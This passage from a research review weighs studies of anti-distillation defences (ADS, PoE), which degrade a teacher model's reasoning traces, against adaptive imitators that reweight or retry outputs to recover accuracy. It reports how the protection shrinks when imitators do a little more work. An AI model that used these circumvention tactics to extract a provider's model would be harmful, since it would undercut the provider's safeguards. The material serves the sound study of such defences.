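Libon and colleagues also changed one part of the interface profile, giving the imitator slightly more control over the reply through a feature that some providers offer and others have withdrawn. Student accuracy rose by about five more points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the imitator recovered almost completely at all five strengths. ADS has the most influence where the teacher's next word is hard to predict, so anything that makes that word more predictable weakens ADS. A test on one service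 is therefore poor evidence of how well ADS will work on another, or on the same service after the provider changes its interface.

### Where the tests depart from the theory

In the game, reweighting helps an imitator whenever some outputs are more valuable than others, whether or not the provider has defended them. In the invented example with bare results, outlines and full solutions, a budget of 0.25 nats raised the imitator's average from 0.70 to 1.27 without any defence. But in the experiments, reweighting undefended traces had almost no effect on accuracy, which went from 57.2 to 56.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 15.2 to 15.3 per cent on MATH. Libon and colleagues likewise found that retrying wrong answers from a teacher without ADS barely changed the student's accuracy.

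One explanation is that ordinary traces from a single teacher are about equally useful, so the imitator gains little by choosing among them. Another is that the traces differ, but the gradient score, which estimates the effect of one small training step, can't be used to separate good traces from slightly better ones. Concentrating on the highest-scoring traces could also reduce the variety the student sees enough to cancel the benefit. The game does not include the harm from reduced variety, which Heo and colleagues found to be large when they chose training data by individual scores. The experiments do not show which of these explanations apply.

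Either way, the finding is bad for the provider. In the invented example, the defence still helped after the imitator had cancelled it, because the imitator would otherwise have improved well beyond its starting point. The real students had almost no room to improve, so an imitator that gets back to the performance it would have had with undefended traces has lost only the effort that took.

It also suggests that the adaptive students gained on defended outputs mostly by avoiding damage that ADS and PoE had spread unevenly across traces. If a defence made every trace slightly less useful, reweighting and retrying would have little to select, but customers would have no good traces either.

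### How far the results reach

Savani and colleagues had tested ADS with the same teacher and arithmetic dataset, and had assumed that the imitator trains on everything it receives. Allouah and colleagues and Libon and colleagues showed that the protection shrinks or disappears when the imitator does a little more work. These two studies are strongest as evidence against a general claim of robustness, because one counterexample is enough to reject such a claim, however small the models are.

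The results are much weaker evidence of how much protection would remain against a commercial rival. Such a rival would train a far larger student and would want it to handle tasks such as long programming projects, not school arithmetic. A larger student might be less affected by damaged text, or it might depend more on the rare, difficult steps that a defence can suppress. Both studies also gave the imitator trusted examples or answer keys, which favours the imitator. But both measured the student straight after distillation, whereas Javaheri and colleagues argue that a realistic imitator would go on to reinforcement learning. Leaving out that step probably favours the provider, so it is hard to say whether protection in practice would be stronger or weaker than measured.

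The two studies support each other less than independent studies would, because they used the same three models and almost the same arithmetic problems. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study by early December 2026. In November, Ngo and Chattopadhyay still described resistance to adaptive imitators as underexplored.

Even the starting point for such a replication is unsettled. Allouah and colleagues found that a passive student reached 34 per cent on GSM8K under ADS when the teacher was 82 per cent accurate. Dao and colleagues measured 50.8 per cent with their own set-up and a slightly less accurate teacher. That difference is about as large as the gain from reweighting, so the training set-up may matter as much as whether the imitator is passive or adaptive.
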